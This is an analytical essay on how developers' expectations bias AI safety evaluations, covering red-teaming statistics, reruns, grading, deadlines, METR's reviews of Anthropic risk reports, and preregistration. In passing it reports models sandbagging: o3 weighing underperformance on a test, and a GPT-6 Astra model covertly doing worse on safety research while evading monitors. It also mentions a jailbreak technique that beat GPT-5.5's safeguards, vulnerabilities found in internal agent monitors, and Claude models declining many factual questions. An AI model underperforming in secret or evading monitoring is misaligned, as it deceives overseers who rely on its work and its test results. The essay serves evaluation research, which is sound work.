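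An elicitation gap can have causes other than an expectation of passing. AISI kept a 2.5-million-token cap in some tests so that it could compare models with each other, though it knew the cap understated what they could do. Technical limits can also cause a gap, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses some of them. For example, testers may train a model on human demonstrations of a task when the model would do better with a strategy no human would use. METR proposes a practical test of whether elicitation was good enough, which is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. The test doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, but someone has to pay for the other team.

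### When the testers stop

In red teaming, the cost of stopping early is easy to calculate. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of breaking a model's safeguards, the chance that $n$ attempts in a row all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 20 failed attempts, the upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is about 14%, so they could still fail one time in seven. After 100 failed attempts, the bound is about 3%.

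A team that expects the safeguards to hold is tempted to stop after 20 failed attempts to break them, because more seem pointless. But safeguards that fail on 3% of attempts would withstand all 20 more than half the time, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

The formula favors the developer because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. Twenty variations on one trick provide much less evidence than twenty different ideas. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a single technique that worked across every kind of malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them, including in long conversations. OpenAI reports that they then built software that reapplied the technique automatically. The measured failure rate might be close to zero before someone thinks of such a technique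 and close to 100% afterwards.

Testers can also favour a pass by checking the score after each batch of runs and stopping as soon as it looks safe, because each check gives the model another chance to pass by luck. METR's protocol allows a developer to keep running the tests until it is 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, but only with a statistical correction for stopping early. Otherwise the developer must treat the model as above the threshold. AISI has released a tool that it says continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Such a rule can stop a test early without favouring a pass, because it depends on the precision of the estimate and not on whether the score looks safe.

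### Looking for bugs after bad news

Disconfirmation bias is psychologists' term for examining expected or welcome results laxly and unwelcome ones rigorously (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2017, *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias*). *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) measures how much this bias affects people checking their own code.

Ferman and Finamor ran their experiment on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first saw results from six real trials of a teaching method, all of them positive. They then analysed data from an invented trial in which the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who mistook 99 for a real score got a wrong answer. The researchers randomly varied whether that answer was a plausible benefit or a surprising harm. The true effect was about zero in both versions.

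Only 7.8% of the applicants who would get the plausible answer caught the mistake at the first opportunity. A surprising answer raised that by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 18%. The evidence is fairly weak. The comparison planned in advance gave a smaller estimate that chance could easily explain, and the more precise 1.4-point estimate came from a comparison that Ferman and Finamor thought of after the experiment. The experiment still isolates expectation unusually well, because the applicants wanted the right answer and had no stake in whether the teaching worked. Perhaps more worrying, over 90% missed the error even when the result should have surprised them.

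AI testers have far more material to check. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by nine models, many with transcripts as long as a novel. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two models used a tool on fewer than half their turns despite an instruction to use one every time. A success rate alone makes all of these look like lack of ability. Nobody can read that many transcripts before a launch, so someone has to choose which ones to open, and people naturally start with the results that surprise them.

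### Discarding and repeating runs

Once testers look for a flaw, they can nearly always find one. *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria* (Neves and Amaral, 2020) gives examples from biology laboratories: the controls looked odd, the animals seemed stressed, or the student running the experiment was clumsy. In the old joke, a Texas sharpshooter fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. The paper uses the term "reverse Texas sharpshooter" for a researcher who paints the target away from the hole, by deciding that a flaw was disqualifying only after seeing the result.

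The effect grows quickly when testers can repeat a run more than once. Consider a dangerous model that has only a 20% chance of passing any one run of a test. If the testers rerun a failure up to twice, and accept a pass whenever they get one, the model passes with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

The developers have more than doubled the model's chance of passing without changing any scores. If they had always done three runs and used the majority result, the model would have passed only about 10% of the time.

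In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) told evaluators to fix or rerun failures caused by bugs, refusals and similar problems, but not to use that discretion to lower the total score. If the score is significantly lower after they have removed or repeated runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may have legitimate reasons to discard a high score, such as the model having memorised the solution, but METR wanted specific evidence in those cases. The rule deliberately makes high scores, which are bad news for the developer, harder to discard than low ones, and this partly offsets the developer's likely bias. However, the rule can't make a team look for spurious failures.

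### Grading, and explaining away a crossed threshold

A lenient grader gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, which in a dangerous-capability test means being strict with the model. A grader who doubts that the model understands virology may mark a vague but usable answer as a failure. In a behaviour test, the same leniency toward the developer leads the grader to call a misleading statement an honest mistake.

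Graders' leniency matters most when a model scores close to a threshold. If 40 of a model's 100 answers clearly succeed and another 20 are borderline, graders can defend any score from 40% to 60%. With a threshold of 50%, how they grade the borderline answers decides the result. Overly strict automatic marking can also distort the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which overly narrow answer ranges led to a 17% underestimate of a model's performance.

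A grader who sees only a model's final answers can also miss important reasons for concern. Kirgis and colleagues describe OpenAI's o3 considering whether to underperform on a test of its abilities before giving an honest answer.

If a score crosses the threshold despite all this, the developer can still conclude, perhaps correctly, that the test was too crude. METR's protocol says that the appropriate response to an early warning will often be to pause and build a better test, because the first one was deliberately cautious. But METR warns that developers might face intense pressure to design the new test to give the result they want.

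Replacing a test after a failure works much like rerunning it. If a pass ends the testing and a failure leads to a new test, the model gets several chances and has to pass only once. Developers can also forget an earlier judgement. Anthropic once called a biology test too saturated to rule out danger, and then, by Stein-Perlman's account, reported a later model's results without repeating the warning.

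The design of many tests makes a crossed threshold easy to explain away. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in 2025 that evaluations needed to be able to rule serious risks in as well as out. If a model fails a quiz about laboratory protocols, the result can provide some reassurance. If it does well, the developer can truthfully say that answering questions is very different from making a weapon. Since a low score supports release and a high score doesn't clearly count against it, it is hard to see how the test could change the decision to release.

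### Deadlines

Most protections against these errors take time, because somebody has to try better tools, read transcripts, or make another 80 attempts to break the safeguards. Under a deadline, testers will sensibly drop whatever they think is least likely to change the conclusion. If they expect a pass, they will drop the work that might have proved them wrong. A deadline therefore gives their expectation more influence, even if nobody asks for a particular result.

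OpenAI's testing periods appear to have become much shorter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3 in 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests who said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. It also describes a report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests. These accounts are second-hand and come from unnamed people. Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of effort, because testers can now automate work they once did by hand.

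Short of time, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. In the model's system card, released in February 2026, the company included a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence the measurement of its own abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this acknowledgment in *Claude Opus 4.6* and objected that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days.

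Companies sometimes slow down development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It used the time to strengthen security and monitoring, and to run smaller tests of how models behave. This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay when it sees a problem, but weaker evidence about what it would do when a test has found nothing and the only reason to wait is that the testers might have missed something.

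### Do safety staff err the other way?

The people who run safety evaluations may not expect models to pass. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Many safety researchers chose the job because they were already worried. Finding a frightening behaviour can also build a researcher's reputation, which a clean result rarely does.

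Critics think this has distorted the research. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming lack basic scientific rigour and rely on selected results, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. A developer might benefit from alarm too. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* conjectures that Anthropic published impressive claims about an unreleased model partly to build excitement before its shares went on sale. If so, a developer may sometimes want a test to show that its model is dangerously capable.

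The objection has some force, so nobody should assume that every error favours a pass. But companies scrutinise alarming results more than reassuring ones. If a researcher reports that a model can help design a pathogen, colleagues who want to launch it will look hard for flaws in the test, while a report that it can't may go unquestioned. This scrutiny is weaker for published experiments that don't affect a launch, so the critics' complaint is probably most justified there.

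Worried employees also don't necessarily control the outcome. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the same period. They alleged that it was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the employees had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but if the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, as the three also said, finding trouble may do less for an employee's standing than the critics suppose.

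If pessimistic staff had the most influence on the results, developers' reports should on the whole be too pessimistic. But researchers at Redwood Research argue that behavioural tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them sound, partly because models probably recognise the tests and testers may not be eliciting the models' full ability to act covertly. Redwood studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, so its researchers have expectations too.

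## What do outside checks of developers' safety claims show?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with developers about how much risk a model poses, but they have sometimes found the evidence weaker than the developer made it sound. METR, which has the longest public record of such reviews, examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026 and each time accepted that the risk was low. In one review it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was low, and in another that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Anthropic's expectation of a good result could explain both problems, but so could haste, secrecy or METR's access to other evidence.

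### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Two versions of the unredacted report, other materials | Agreed, but wanted more analysis |
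| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | The internal report only | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and models have not reached the early-warning threshold | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed about the risk, but thought models might have crossed the threshold |

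In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They did this as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by two other employees and an external review by METR.

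Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with the report's conclusion and thought the exercise came much closer than usual to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

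The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, which Anthropic sent on February 11 and March 3, 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but worried that Anthropic's tests had missed some misbehaviour and that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March 3 version.

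### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

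According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also pointed to its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

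Sixteen answers can rule out little. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not do their work, and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 17% of similar staff could still have disagreed (the 95% upper bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/16}$, from the formula for failed red-teaming attempts). Those who disagreed might also have been the ones who had learned to get the most out of the model.

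METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and so as evidence for a pass. The error hardly changes the bound, which is 18% for 15 answers. A single error could easily have gone the other way, so it is weak evidence of bias, but people who expect a "no" are unlikely to catch this kind of error.

METR's most consequential criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. An employee could truthfully say that the model was no substitute for a researcher even if a thousand employees using it made the company much faster. METR recommended that Anthropic report other measures that would give earlier warning.

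METR published its May review in two versions because Anthropic planned to revise the report. The original review covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one accounts for the planned changes. METR recommends the original. If it had published only the updated review, readers would have seen a corrected report and a milder critique without learning how weak the first argument was. Publishing both also lets outsiders see what a developer thought was good enough before anyone objected, which is more useful evidence of the developer's habits than the corrected report.

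*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the fourth review, was more limited. The three METR reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor edits after feedback from the company but did not change their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

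### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Anthropic gave METR far more to work with for the last of the five reviews, which METR carried out alongside its own investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. This bears directly on a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

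METR received test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR describing its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow". METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, probably the people who knew most about measuring the speed-up. That surely improved the analysis, but it also meant that METR got much of its information from people who already had views on the answer.

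In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index for Anthropic's models rises faster from around October 2025. METR divided the later slope by the earlier one and got a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, helped raise this estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that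 its figure was higher because it included newer models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than doing research alone. METR had raised this possibility in May, when it criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation.

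Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. On average, users of the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR had been just as sceptical of a staff survey with a reassuring result.

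METR also doesn't seem to have expected this estimate. It explained that a large acceleration would have surprised it, because research normally gets harder as it advances and progress has depended on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was wrong to be surprised. Still, the evidence moved the reviewers away from their starting view, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the result.

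The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. The comparison also depends on progress in the earlier period having been normal. If normal progress were 20% faster than that, the speed-up would be about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2). But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and automating more research could speed up progress again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

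### What the public could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

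Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious if the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, but it also serves the company's commercial interest. No outsider can tell how much of the missing material each reason justified.

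The redactions limit what other people can learn from the exercise. An outside statistician can't check whether the hidden evidence supports 1.5 better than 2, and METR said its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine that evidence. The redactions probably didn't make the findings more flattering to Anthropic. A few weeks before a planned stock market listing, METR published a conclusion the company had reason to dislike.

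### How the August report described the speed-up

METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

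*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

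The public sentence was accurate, at least on Anthropic's central estimate. But the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the indicator could not show which side of the threshold the company was on. Whether 1.97 counts as a pass therefore depends on the burden of proof. It passes if a developer must act only once it is sure it has crossed the threshold, but fails if the developer must act unless it is sure it hasn't. In its public wording, Anthropic followed the first rule without telling readers how close the result was.

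This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of a developer and an outsider interpreting much the same figures differently, and the developer's interpretation was the more convenient one for it. But the case doesn't show that Anthropic's expectations caused the difference. Its staff may have had good reasons to think the estimate was too high, and the company may have kept the number private for the same reasons it later redacted METR's report. METR was also looking back in November, with months of newer data showing that the trend had continued.

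McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore accepted the practical consequence of meeting the threshold without quite accepting that it had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, based on her colleagues' report and the text of the policy.

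### Checks on other developers and other claims

METR's reviews of one company are a narrow sample. A few other checks are available, and they differ from METR's in what the outsiders were able to do.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone could download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It then asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. OpenAI added training data on fixing failed laboratory protocols, built a new test of that skill with answers the model could not have seen, and tried running the model with stronger software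 tools. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 public summary of its own recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

This kind of review can do more good than a verdict on a finished report because the developer can still improve the test. The changes made the test harder to pass, which suggests that OpenAI's first attempt underestimated what an attacker could do, or at least didn't settle the question. But OpenAI chose which recommendations to follow, and it followed half of them.

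Outsiders have also attacked developers' systems directly. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These testers found faults that the companies' own staff apparently hadn't, whereas METR mostly agreed with the companies when it reviewed documents. This contrast is limited evidence against the companies' safety claims, because skilled attackers nearly always find something and a vulnerability does not by itself disprove a claim of low overall risk.

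In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own behaviour and safeguard tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better in most of the simulated situations, which suggests that it did not simply favour its own products. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with requests for harmful help. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less resistant than o3 to some attempts to break their safeguards. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

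Each company knew that its rival would see the results and could reply, which gave it a reason to be fair that it lacks when testing alone. No release decision depended on the outcome, because all the models were already on sale. The exercise shows that developers can report unflattering comparisons, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when a launch is at stake.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 183 evaluations that other sources published afterward. It covers topics such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers, which overlap only partly with the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's reports. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful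 content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers could report reliably on where their training data came from or what training cost, and in interviews they indicated that such disclosures were often a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

This is the largest comparison of the two groups, and it suggests that they choose to measure different things. It doesn't establish that developers get different answers to the same question. A company might skip a bias test because it expects to pass, because it fears it will fail, or because no customer asked for one.

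### How much weight should the agreements carry?

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in all five reviews. This counts in the company's favour, because we would expect a developer with badly distorted judgement to sometimes call a risk very low when a well-informed outsider disagreed.

Agreement between developers and outside reviewers doesn't count for much here, because these were probably easy cases. If nearly everyone who knows the models thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, then a careful developer, a careless one and an outside reviewer will all reach that conclusion. In the case covered by the May review, Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was still right, much as Meta had been right about a model whose hacking ability it had badly underestimated. Errors in reasoning will start to produce wrong conclusions only when a model is close to being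 dangerous. Only one of the five reviews dealt with a result close to a threshold, and in that review METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold.

Anthropic chose to have METR review its reports, and a developer with a weaker case can decline to invite anyone, so the reviewed reports are not a random sample of developers' claims. Reviewers who start from the developer's report may also adopt its framing. METR's reviews typically summarize Anthropic's case before assessing it, which makes it easier to spot a weak step than a risk the developer never thought of. In May, however, METR did identify a risk that Anthropic had not thought of.

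Developers have also disclosed serious problems that no outsider had found first. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. OpenAI added that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour. A company determined to show that its models were safe would have had little reason to publish this. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report revealed alarming things the company didn't have to disclose.

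Such disclosures are good evidence that developers don't simply hide whatever looks bad, but weaker evidence about expectancy effects, because expectations can affect whether a developer finds a problem in the first place. OpenAI could report the covert underperformance only because staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and someone had then run the comparison. If everyone had assumed that the low scores reflected hard tasks, the company would have had no finding to publish, even though it was just as honest.

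The disagreements are also hard to interpret, because in each case the outsiders differed from the developer in expectation and in at least one other respect, and any of those differences might have produced the disagreement. In November, METR had newer data than Anthropic had in August. In May, METR could use its own tests and several months of public experience with the model. SecureBio's reviewers of gpt-oss knew biology that an AI company's staff may not.

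### A comparison that would isolate expectation

The exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI comes closest to a design that could separate these explanations. Suppose both companies ran the same behaviour tests on both companies' models, with the same tools, time and access. Write $r_{AO}$ for the rate of problems that Anthropic's testers find in OpenAI's model, $r_{AA}$ for the rate they find in their own, and so on. The average leniency of each company towards its own model is then

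$$L = \frac{(r_{AO} - r_{AA}) + (r_{OA} - r_{OO})}{2}$$

In an invented example, Anthropic's testers find problems in 10% of conversations with Claude and 16% with GPT, while OpenAI's testers find them in 14% with Claude and 12% with GPT. Then $L$ is (6 + 2) ÷ 2, or 4 percentage points. Stricter testers raise both of their company's figures, and a model that behaves worse does so in both companies' tests, so these differences cancel out. $L$ therefore measures how differently testers treat a model because it is their own company's.

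In 2025 the two companies used different tests, so nobody can do this calculation with their results. Even with identical tests, $L$ would reflect conflicts of interest and familiarity as well as expectation. Testers who know their own model well may find more problems in it, which would hide some leniency, so visiting testers would need help from the people who built the model. To separate expectation from financial interest, the organisers could add outside testers with no stake in either company and give some of them a false expectation, as Rosenthal did with his students.

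Risk reports need a different comparison because they depend mainly on judgement rather than measurement. A developer could give the same unredacted evidence to two outside groups and ask each for the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. One group would read the developer's conclusion first, and the other would see only the evidence. A consistent gap between them over many reports would show how much the developer's expectation influences its reviewers. A gap between the evidence-only group and the developer's own assessors, working from the same file at the same time, would show how much the developer's position affects its judgement. In August 2026, the evidence-only group would have seen the figure of 1.97 without the published statement that it was less than two.

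## What can preregistration fix in a safety evaluation?

Preregistration can stop a developer from secretly changing the rules after seeing a result. The developer records the test plan, analysis and decision rule beforehand, so later dropping a task with an unwelcome result, switching to a more lenient measure or raising the threshold would leave a trace. Preregistration doesn't fix a test too weak to find the danger, because a developer can register a weak test and follow the plan perfectly. In other sciences, it seems to work best when somebody reviews the plan and researchers can't withdraw it. Without that scrutiny, it may do little to curb selective reporting.

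Preregistration separates confirmatory work, which tests a prediction stated in advance, from exploratory work, which searches data for something interesting. Suppose a team tests a model on ten topics in biology and the model does worst at virology. This is decent evidence of a weakness if the team predicted it, but if they only noticed it afterwards, it may be luck, because one of the ten topics had to come last. Most discoveries start with exploration, which is a problem only when someone presents the finding as a prediction.

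A registered report goes further than ordinary preregistration. Journal reviewers read the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. The researchers then have less reason to want a positive result. The closest equivalent in AI would be for an outside body to approve the test plan, and for the developer to promise to publish the result, before either knew the score.

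### Evidence from other sciences

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

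Registration is a plausible cause because in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the investigators hadn't had to declare a main outcome in advance, they could have presented one of those measures as the main outcome, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

But this is only a before-and-after comparison. Over the same years, ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more directly involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin argued against some other explanations, such as a move away from placebo comparisons, but declined to say that registration had caused the drop.

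Registered reports in psychology show a similar gap. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This comparison isn't an experiment either, because researchers chose which format to use. Someone who doubts a famous finding might choose a registered report to test it because the journal can't reject the paper for a negative result.

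Ordinary preregistration, which usually involves no review, has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. They expected fewer positive results among the preregistered studies, but found 69%, compared with 68% among the unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often included a calculation to justify the sample size. So writing a plan may improve a study even if it doesn't prevent selective reporting. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because researchers registered their most promising trials early.

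Parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic powers, may show what makes the difference. The University of Edinburgh has run a registry for parapsychology studies since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have sent nearly all of them back for revision. Accepted plans become public, and researchers can't change or withdraw them after testing starts. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found that 16% of the hypotheses in this registry were supported, compared with 47% in unregistered studies from the same journals.

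If psychic powers don't exist, as most scientists believe, then nearly all of those positive results are mistakes, which makes parapsychology an unusually good field for counting mistakes. Researchers again chose whether to register, and Watt helped to found the registry, so the investigators may have had expectations of their own. The 16% is also about three times what chance would usually produce, and registration can't fix an experiment that lets participants pick up the answer by ordinary means.

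### Plans that nobody checks

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their original plans. Two studies followed the plan exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 contained at least one change that the article did not fully disclose.

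Not every change matters. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an 81st by mistake, and disclosed it. But 12 of the 27 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis. A decision made after seeing the result can do the most harm in these two areas.

Medicine has required registration for longer and has a similar problem. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools earlier reviews of more than 6,000 studies, nearly all clinical. An estimated 29% to 37% of studies had a main outcome that didn't match the registration or protocol. Many of the earlier reviews didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the mismatch, so the share of studies with undisclosed mismatches is lower by an unknown amount.

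Some preregistered plans contain too little detail for anyone to tell whether a study departed from them. *The Uptake of Preregistration* describes 134 sports science articles that stated a hypothesis and cited a preregistration. For 80 of them, the preregistration contained no hypothesis, and for another 13 it contained a different one.

A registered safety evaluation would therefore need a precise plan and someone to compare the report with it. "We will exclude invalid runs," for example, would be too vague to check. Claesen and colleagues found this kind of comparison surprisingly hard because authors changed their terminology between plan and article and left out details in both.

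### Proposals for AI

AI researchers rarely preregister their experiments. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that the field's conferences and journals don't require preregistration, and that workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences.

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that preregistration is needed more in AI than in psychology, because trying another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro lists about 30 choices that can influence a result. Researchers choose the model's version and settings, how many tokens and which tools it gets, the wording of the prompt, and the tasks. Later they choose how to handle refusals, when to retry, which runs to exclude, and which measure to report.

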